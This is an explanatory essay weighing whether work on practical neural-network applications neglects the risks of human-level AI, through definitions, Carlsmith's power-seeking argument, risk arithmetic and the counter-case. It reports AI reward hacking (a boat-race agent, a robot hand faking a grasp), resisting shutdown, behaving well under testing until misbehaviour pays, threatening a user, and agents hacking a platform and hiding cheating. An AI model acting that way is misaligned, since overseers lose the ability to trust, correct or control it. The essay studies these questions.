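# Does the focus on practical uses of neural networks neglect the risks of human-level AI?

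## What the charge of neglect claims

Most people who work on neural networks, the software behind today's chatbots, translators and face recognisers, want to build something useful. Critics charge that this focus leaves far too few people preparing, while there is time, for machines that match humans at all mental tasks. If the same line of work produces such machines, they argue, the consequences could be enormous and impossible to undo. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a field split over whether to act on this risk. One group held that the possible catastrophe was large enough to justify action now, even if the machines were decades or centuries away. The other found the fear speculative and premature, and preferred to deal with AI that existed or soon would.

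The founders of AI research aimed at human-level thought. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Early predictions of success then failed, funding shrank in what researchers call an "AI winter", and most of the field moved to smaller problems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's near-term focus to that retreat. A near-term focus gives priority to the uses and harms of systems that exist or will exist within a few years. Conitzer (2016), writing as an insider in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, says that researchers had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and that the smaller problems were real obstacles whose solution often did some good straight away.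 When the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, spoke at a major AI conference in Phoenix in 2016, some researchers complained that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. Conitzer assumed that most of the others shrugged and went back to work, which is roughly what the critics object to.

### Neural networks, single tasks and human-level AI

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, arranged in layers and loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. When its output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image-processing network whose early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers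 combine into faces or objects. Training finds patterns that no programmer could spell out, which makes the method powerful but also means that developers cannot fully predict what a trained network will do.

For most of the field's history, an AI system did one job, and researchers call such systems narrow. Conitzer mentions software that scheduled the Hubble Space Telescope's observations, and programs that beat human champions at chess with special-purpose techniques. Those techniques were largely useless for the board game Go, let alone for anything outside games. Today's leading neural networks no longer fit the description, since a single general-purpose system such as ChatGPT can summarise a report, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. So "practical use" now covers products much broader than a chess program, and people disagree about how far those products are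 from human-level AI.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. A single such system could draft a contract, find the fault in a power station from its logs, design a laboratory experiment, and learn an unfamiliar specialism about as well as a trained adult. The term describes what the system can do, whether or not it is conscious.

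Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of human-level AI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide that standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and propose testing machines with tasks adapted from psychologists' tests for people. They distinguish this standard from "economy-level" AI, since a machine could pass without the specialised know-how that employers pay for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several others on the ground that human cognition is not really general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The charge of neglect can hold despite a fair amount of this vagueness, because it concerns machines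 capable enough to change the world irreversibly, whatever they are called. The vagueness is a bigger problem for forecasts, since two people who give different dates for human-level AI may simply have different machines in mind.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Good's argument links human-level AI to superintelligence. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine might build a better one, and the gap between machines and people could widen quickly. Whether this would happen is an open question, and the charge of neglect does not strictly depend on it.

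An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A medical chatbot whose bad advice kills a patient causes a terrible harm, but not an existential one, because people can withdraw the chatbot and carry on. The standard AI example is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those capabilities in that way, and a setting that gives the systems the access to do it. Some experts think this could end in extinction; others think it implausible, either because the capabilities will never develop or because monitoring would catch the behaviour in time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that if control is impossible to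 regain, the result might be a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely, instead of extinction. Nobody could correct the mistake and try again after any of these outcomes.

### Two things called trial and error

The phrase "trial and error" causes confusion in this debate because people use it to describe both a way of training neural networks and a way of making technology safe.

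The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025) calls this "trial and error" in describing DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The mechanism is plainest in an experimental forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that model attempted problems and earned reward by simple rules. One rule checked accuracy, for instance by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running the code the model had written. Another checked that the response was in the required format. Training then favoured whatever had scored well.

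Trial and error in the engineer's sense means that people learn by using a technology, observing its failures and correcting them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the last stage in the life of an AI product, when developers gather feedback from users after release, track how the system performs, and update it to fix problems that came up in real use. They also recall that an early version of a leading chatbot occasionally produced threats, telling one user that it could blackmail and hack them. Developers can work on a fault like this once it shows up in use.

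DeepSeek's model shows why the two need to be kept apart. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero good at reasoning, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The rules rewarded correct answers in the right format, and output that mixed English and Chinese could satisfy both requirements. People noticed the problem and changed the training, adding examples of readable, conversational reasoning and also training for consistent language. Reinforcement learning corrects only what the reward measures, so fixing other faults depends on someone noticing them and still being able to act.

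A network can also do well throughout training and still learn the wrong aim. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is a small failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In a game the failure does no harm, and the researchers can move the coin and train again. People who make the charge of neglect are concerned with cases where there might be no second chance, so they doubt that engineers can rely on trial and error to fix such failures.

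### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The two sides are often called "near-term" and "long-term", which suggests that they disagree about dates. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) looked at how writers on AI ethics use these terms and found that they mix four separate dimensions.

| Dimension | What usually goes with "near-term" | What usually goes with "long-term" |
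|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems of today | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far into the future |
| Certainty | Problems that are fairly well understood | Problems that are uncertain or speculative |
| Extremity | Harms at any scale | Harms that are very large in scale |

Each row is a spectrum, and a person can stand at different points on different rows. A single author can also switch between rows. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who in a 2017 career guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced.

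The mixture hides whole topics, especially the lasting effects of systems already in use. Some American courts, for example, have used software to judge how dangerous a defendant is. Baum reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, complained that racial bias in such evaluations led to harsher sentences for African Americans. Although the software's capabilities are modest, its effects may last. A longer sentence can end someone's career and deprive a family of its income, and developers may use the resulting records to build the next system. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices of this kind could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Baum leaves open the possibility that they matter little in the long run compared with a truly transformative AI. Either way, this question about the far future arises even without human-level AI.

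Confusion between the dimensions has also led people to answer arguments nobody made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI posed no threat to humanity, citing a survey of experts who did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not addressed why Bostrom's book was influential. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. They think the real disagreement was over how important the problem is and how much anyone can usefully do about it today. They also suspect that much of the hostility between the camps comes from a tension between the last two rows of the table, because the most extreme outcomes tend to be the most uncertain.

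In these terms, the charge of neglect is about advanced capabilities and extreme impacts. It does not depend on advanced AI arriving soon, and it does not apply to someone who studies how today's systems will affect society over fifty years.

### The charge in five premises

Critics rarely set the argument out step by step. A reasonable reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Human-level AI would have very large consequences, some of them perhaps irreversible.
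2. The chance that it arrives within a period relevant to decisions today is not negligible.
3. Work done before it arrives can lower the risk.
4. People do less of this work than the risk warrants, because effort goes to applications.
5. Correcting failures after they happen will not suffice.

If all five hold, the focus on practical uses does neglect the risk of human-level AI.

Premises 1 to 3 combine like factors in a multiplication. Let *p* be the probability that human-level AI arrives and goes badly wrong, *L* the loss if it does, and *r* the fraction of the risk that early work would remove. The expected benefit of that work is then *p* × *L* × *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a hundred, *L* is the lives of eight billion people, and *r* is a tenth. The expected benefit is eight million lives. This is why some people on the long-term side are unmoved by the objection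 that disaster is unlikely; Baum describes them as holding that any nonzero probability of such an outcome makes it worth attention. But if *r* is zero, the expected benefit is zero, however large *L* is. If nobody can do useful work before the machines exist, the danger may be a reason to worry, or even to stop building them, but it gives no reason to fund research now.

Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that too little work is done on the risk, which requires a standard for how much is enough. A problem is neglected if it gets less money, labour or attention than its stakes and the prospects of progress warrant, so a small field is not necessarily neglected, and a fast-growing one may still be. At a 2016 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, there was a call to devote 10% of the AI research budget to the technology's effects on society. Conitzer remarked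 that AI researchers might not welcome diverting money when funding was already tight. The 10% figure at least specifies how much would be enough, which many complaints of neglect do not. The second claim is that the focus on applications causes the shortage of work on the risk. The cause might instead be a lack of good ideas, in which case fewer applications would not produce more safety research.

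Premise 5 depends on the word "irreversible" in premise 1. If people could repair even very large damage, they might reasonably wait, learn from the first failures and spend the money when they understood the problem better. Bengio and colleagues call the general predicament an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may choose measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Premise 5 in effect claims that, for this risk, waiting is the worse mistake.

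Critics of the charge dispute different premises. Those who would work on applications first dispute premises 2 and 3 because they consider human-level AI too distant or too ill-defined for useful work today. Andrew Ng made this point by comparing such concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Those who put present harms first dispute the claim about quantity in premise 4, and many add the distraction argument, that concern about existential risk draws attention and resources away from people whom AI is already hurting. People who see advanced AI as a normal technology deny premise 1, at least the part about irreversible consequences. Others accept that the risk deserves more work but reject the "because" in premise 4, since they think work on present systems and work on future ones need not compete. Defenders of trial and error deny premise 5, and many favour iterative deployment,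 in which developers release successive systems and use what they learn from each release to make the next one safer.

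## The case that the larger risk is being neglected

The worry about losing control of machines is as old as the field. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that the first machine able to design better machines would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He still thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

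Later writers turned these remarks into an argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on human choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, his highest estimate for any single risk.

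Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, makes the charge of neglect most directly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He says companies are racing towards human-level AI and beyond, while nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. Because laws and treaties take years or decades to set up, he thinks work on them should start before such systems exist. He grants that people no longer routinely ridicule the subject, but argues that governments and companies still do far less than the danger calls for.

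In September 2026 a mathematician named Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in public express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

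Both men fear a system that improves itself until it is far beyond human ability, and both said that present models are not the danger. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told CNN that current models could at worst hack into systems and damage infrastructure, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on the scale needed to cause extinction.

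These statements are evidence of what some well-placed people believe. Coxon left before any of his shares vested, which weakens, in his case, the usual suspicion that talk of doom helps to sell AI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* also reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He was predicting that the race would force companies to do so. Whether he and Hubinger are right depends on an argument that neither set out in his posts.

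### How people could lose control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest version of that argument. It starts from the fact that humans transformed the planet mainly through their minds. Chimpanzees are now at the mercy of a cleverer species, and people who build something cleverer than themselves might end up in the same position. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. And unlike chimpanzees, who did nothing to steer human evolution, people will choose how to build and train their machines.

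The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the starting point. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit. In his view, any system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that if this trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. That answers the objection to the word "intelligence". The need for experiments is a better objection because it limits how fast a machine could surpass people, but it does not show that the machine would stop at the human level.

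What happens then depends on the machine's goals. Here, a system has a goal if it compares possible plans by how well they lead to some result and acts on the best one, whether or not it feels anything. Developers do not write such goals into a neural network. In reinforcement learning, they choose only what to reward, and whatever goal the network ends up with is a by-product of training.

Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want. Carlsmith describes an agent in a boat race that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another case, people rated how well a robot hand grasped an object, and the hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

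A network can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, as the coin-collecting agent did. During training the coin was always in the same place, so getting the coin and going to that spot earned the same reward, and training did not favor one goal over the other. Carlsmith adds the example of human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who want sex and status and use contraception.

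All these faults are easy to fix once someone sees them. But human feedback works only when the people giving it can tell good behaviour from bad, and that gets harder as systems do things their supervisors cannot follow. Bengio describes a related problem with instructions. Suppose a system has a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the goal is hard to reach within the rule, the system looks for interpretations that fit the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, as company lawyers look for loopholes in a statute.

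The faulty products described so far could be dangerous because very different goals give a system the same reasons to gain resources and resist correction, an idea known as instrumental convergence. For example, more money and computing power would help a system that manages investments over many years, whatever exactly it is trying to maximise. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off or given a new goal, because either would stop it from pursuing its current one. Russell illustrates the problem of being switched off with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

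A small experiment shows the beginnings of this. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the other team. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks together as barricades. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get past them, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. The agents received no direct reward for controlling blocks or ramps. Carlsmith does not put much weight on this result, because the simulated world was very simple and it is unclear how much the agents planned.

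Critics answer that plenty of intelligent people show no interest in domination. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how easily they could gain power. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He takes more seriously the objection that evolution often rewarded the pursuit of power, whereas developers can train against it. They might produce a system that plans for a wrong goal without ever considering plans that involve gaining power. For instance, an electricity controller might wrongly favour one town during storms but never try to hack into other computers or stop engineers from overriding it. Carlsmith hopes this proves easy but doubts that anyone should count on it, because the system would have to understand that power would help and still consistently ignore that option.

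Correction also gets harder as AI systems become more capable. A weak system that misbehaves is easy to catch and retrain. A more capable one with long-term goals might work out that open misbehaviour leads to retraining, and so behave well during tests and long after release, until it had more to gain by misbehaving. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up, as such a system might. For this reason, there may not be a second chance to correct it.

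Rapid progress in AI could increase the risk. Bengio points out that one AI system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and he thinks AI might then go from human level to superintelligence in months. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned such forecasts, partly because good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden leap, though he expects a slower rise to give people more chances to respond with recalls, laws and treaties. He also does not think a power-seeking system would be certain to win.

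Two long-standing defenders of technological progress, writing in Breakthrough Journal, reject the idea of misalignment as incoherent. They complain that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it breaks an instruction by hacking a website to find an answer. They also argue that there is no single human will to align a machine with, since armies are building weapons that kill on purpose. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, because that argument concerns systems that gain power in ways their designers did not intend. People who disagree about politics and war can still agree that a system has gained power in this way.

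The same essay also unintentionally supports the loss-of-control argument. Discussing the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the essay says that undetected cheating during training had earned reward, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. The essay uses this to show that the agents had no will of their own, but the argument never required one. It says the wrong behaviour would arise from exactly this kind of training, which rewards undetected cheating.

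### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, unlike most writers, assigns a probability to each step of his argument. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Such a system might be unable to do much of what people do, so it could arrive before human-level AI as defined here.

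| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability if the premises above it hold |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
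| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The two premises at 40% affect the total most, because they have the most room to change. Someone certain of both would get a total of 32% from the other four figures, while certainty about the last premise would barely change the total. Lowering either 40% premise to 4% would reduce the total to half a percent.

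Carlsmith is unsure about the third premise because testing should expose many problems, and training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. Deceiving the testers is also a fairly specific behaviour that only some systems would have reason to attempt. But he also notes that competition could tempt less careful developers to release systems they do not fully trust. He doubts the fifth premise because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the end of human control.

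The first premise was a forecast about AI progress, for which he invited readers to substitute their own figure. A reader who is now sure that such systems will exist by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if the other figures stay the same. The incentive to build systems that plan also looks less doubtful than it did in 2021, now that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have produced autonomous agents.

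These numbers are all uncertain. When Carlsmith put low and high values into each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his own central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. A long chain of premises may also bias the answer downwards, since people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to the first version by then. He also mentions a bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues already worried about it.

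The report does not address a large part of the charge of neglect. Carlsmith says he is not asking what anyone can do about the risk, or how work on it compares with work on other problems. Even if he is right that human-level AI might well have irreversible consequences, soon enough to matter now, it does not follow that money spent today would lower the risk, or that too little is being spent.

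### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. One saves 10,000 lives for certain. The other slightly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of lives saved by the second programme is the reduction in probability multiplied by 8 billion.

If the programme lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, eighty times as many as the certain programme. If it lowers the chance by 0.0001 points, or one in a million, it saves 8,000 in expectation, and the donor should prefer the certain 10,000. The two programmes save the same expected number of lives if the reduction is 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 in a million.

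This sum leaves out future generations, so the comparison works even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Many people associate concern about extinction with the view that trillions of possible descendants matter as much as the living, and they reject the concern because they reject that view.

It does need a probability. The table shows the share of the total risk that the programme would have to remove to match saving 10,000 lives for certain.

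| Chance of the catastrophe without the programme | Share of that risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| 0.0001% | impossible, even if it removed the whole risk |

Whether the risk is 10% or half a percent therefore matters less than people who disagree about it think, at least for deciding whether to pay for some research. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can reasonably decline to pay. For everyone in between, the harder question is whether the programme would remove even one part in 4,000 of the risk, which nobody can measure either.

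A programme meant to reduce the risk might also increase it. Coxon says, for example, that Anthropic understands the stakes but has joined the race because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. Joining lowers the risk if that belief is right, but adds a competitor to the race if it is wrong. Suppose a programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain falls from 800,000 lives to 16,000. At 50.5% against 49.5% it is 8,000, so the certain programme is again the better choice, and no one can judge the chances finely enough to tell those two cases apart.

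The example also assumes that everyone dies. Carlsmith's 5% is the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which some or many people might survive, so his figure can't be used directly to calculate expected deaths.

### Thorstad's objections and the problem of tiny probabilities

The numbers are much larger when future people are included. In 2013 Bostrom used a figure of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives on Earth and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad has criticized this kind of calculation at length.

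*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) makes his central point with a short calculation. The calculation assumes that each century of human life has the value *v* and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century. Surviving the present century is then worth *v* for this century, *v*(1 − *r*) for the next, and so on, for a total of *v*/*r*. If this century's risk falls by a fraction *f*, the chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f* × *v*.

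Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, however high the risk is, because the more dangerous the world is, the sooner humanity will probably die out anyway. So pessimism about the risk does not make work on it more valuable. If the risk is one in six per century and each century has 10 billion lives, Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth about 600 lives instead of 100 million.

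In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that some estimates treat a small cut in the total risk over all of future history as a modest goal, though it would require very low risk century after century. He also says these estimates ignore the other dangers humanity will still face and assume too readily that the future population will be huge.

The standard reply is that the present is unusually dangerous. If humanity survives it and the risk then falls close to zero for good, the calculation again includes a long future and the large numbers that come with it. Thorstad thinks the case for such a steep and lasting fall is weak. Some people expect aligned superintelligence to cause the fall by removing the other risks, which is possible but assumes a great deal about machines that do not exist.

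His objections seriously weaken arguments that rely on trillions of descendants. They hardly affect the donor's choice between the two programmes, because that choice doesn't count people who are not yet born. The risk of dying in a later catastrophe doesn't change the comparison, since it applies both to people who escape an AI catastrophe and to the 10,000 people whom the certain programme saves.

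A different worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, does apply. Suppose a stranger asks for ten pounds and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so a strict follower of expected value would pay him, and would pay anyone else who made a large enough promise. Most people conclude that something goes wrong with expected value when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are vast, but they disagree about what.

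Defenders of the case reply that a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe is nothing like one in a billion, and that people buy insurance against events much less likely than 5%. This is right about the chance of catastrophe, but an AI programme might lower that chance by only a few in a million. A car safety device that lowered each of 8 billion people's risk of death by 1.25 in a million would almost certainly save about 10,000 lives, while an AI programme with the same expected benefit would almost certainly save nobody. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved will see no difference, but a donor who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good has a reason to choose the device.

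The defenders' best answer is to consider the whole effort rather than a single grant. A thousand programmes that each remove 0.001 percentage points of risk would together remove a full point, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a disaster is nothing unusual. Voters and soldiers also contribute to outcomes that none of them is likely to decide alone. But this answer works only if the individual contributions are real, so it still matters where the numbers come from.

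### Estimates without a method

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures ranging from the 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the 99.99% given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered 10–20%, says any such number is a wild guess.

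Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upwards, in the hope of learning about the larger ones from the smaller ones. The forecasts put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. That is well below Hubinger's figure, but his was for the death of everyone. There is no record of past cases to check either forecast against.

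In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such numbers at all, because a percentage looks like the product of a tested method when it may be only a guess. Their objection is also partly political. A government that restricts what people may do has to be able to explain why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an adequate explanation. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts other questions about AI.

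This is a convincing criticism of the numbers, but it does not show that the risk is small. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot even list the possible large-scale harms they would need to assign probabilities to, and that they tend to imagine future disasters as similar to past ones. Estimates could therefore be too low. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of expressing uncertainty that don't require a single probability. A government that does nothing is also making a decision under uncertainty, even if it never estimates the probabilities.

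The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* puts it on those who warn of catastrophe, because the possibility of extinction can make almost any sacrifice seem justified. The article's model is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it could not, and went ahead with the first test three years later. Bengio puts the burden on those who say there is nothing to worry about. The atomic example supports his position at least as well, because the physicists checked before the test and had equations that could settle the question, while AI developers are going ahead without any comparable calculation.

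The writers in Breakthrough Journal would prefer to drop extinction as the standard. They point to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A test that excludes a disaster of that size is too narrow, and the donor's arithmetic supports the writers' view. For a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, the break-even reduction is one in ten thousand, or 0.01 percentage points. If the same money would reduce the probability of such a disaster by eighty times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction, the two deserve equal funding. Extinction deserves special priority only for people who also count the generations that would never be born, and Thorstad's objections are strongest on that point.

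The essay also reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any commercially released model with reasonable safeguards. Hubinger and Coxon would largely agree about today's models, since they fear later ones. But without such evidence, the case rests on an argument about how training works and on forecasts of what it will produce, and only small-scale examples support it so far.

The certainty the case needs depends on what its supporters propose. More alignment research would cost little compared with the stakes, so even a risk of well under 1% would justify it if the research had a fair prospect of working. Coxon has also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would delay any medical and economic benefits of better models. A government would need a much better reason to impose that ban than anyone's guess at the probability.

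## The case for working on applications first

Most AI researchers do not work on the risks of human-level AI, and few made that choice by weighing probabilities. Conitzer attributes the choice to the broken promises and lost funding of the field's early decades.

The people who stayed in the field wanted other scientists to respect them, so many who worked on machine learning, in which computers learn from data, stopped calling themselves AI researchers. They also had a technical reason for caution. Each time a program passed a supposed test of intelligence, researchers found that the hard problems lay elsewhere and concluded that important components were still missing. Planning for human-level AI therefore seemed premature.

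Bostrom faced a difficult audience in Phoenix in 2016. On a panel after his talk, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted that this was in the nature of the subject. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves as Bostrom described, and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, compared the discussion to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately thinking of all the ways to abuse it.

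Etzioni's joke gives a reason a scientist might avoid the subject, but it is not evidence that the danger is small, since nobody can have data on a machine that does not exist. Dietterich's question is harder to answer, because if nobody can name an experiment, it is unclear what research someone who took Bostrom seriously would do.

### The argument for waiting

The case for applications starts from the good that AI can do now, and it doesn't depend on human-level AI being impossible, or even unlikely. Conitzer's colleagues hoped to prevent road deaths, improve healthcare and widen access to education. A researcher who leaves such work to study superintelligence gives up a measurable benefit for an unmeasurable one.

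She also takes on a job that may be impossible for now. Engineers make machines safe by studying how particular designs fail, and LeCun has compared the task to making turbojets safe before anyone had invented one. No one knows how long the wait will be, either. Conitzer points out that looking ahead from 2016 to the end of the century is like looking back to before Turing's 1936 paper, which laid the theoretical foundation for computer science.

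Much early work on the risks of human-level AI will therefore be wasted. If one early project in ten applies to the machines people eventually build, each useful result takes ten times as much work as it would take a researcher who waited until the design was known. That researcher would probably also have better tools.

The benefits count more heavily against some proposals than others. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If driverless cars would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 120,000 more deaths. By the same arithmetic as in the donor's choice, a year's delay would be justified only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 15 in a million. Someone who wants to stop all AI development has to show at least that much, but someone who wants a few hundred more people to study alignment does not, because their work would not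 delay driverless cars.

Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, have gone further and accused people who warn about AI of ignoring its benefits or opposing them. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He adds that accidents destroy benefits. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the nuclear industry shrank, and from 1991 to 2010 it added capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. This is good evidence that a careless industry can lose its market. But people who think the public overreacted to those accidents will conclude that frightening talk can also lead to deaths by keeping a useful technology out of use.

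The point about forecasts supports the case least. Conitzer himself recalls that most researchers had dismissed training neural networks with many layers, the approach behind deep learning, until the few who persisted began to get impressive results. Researchers had underestimated progress even over just a few years. If experts cannot forecast progress, they cannot know that human-level AI is far away, so they have less reason to delay work on its risks than if they knew it was a century off.

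### Overpopulation on Mars

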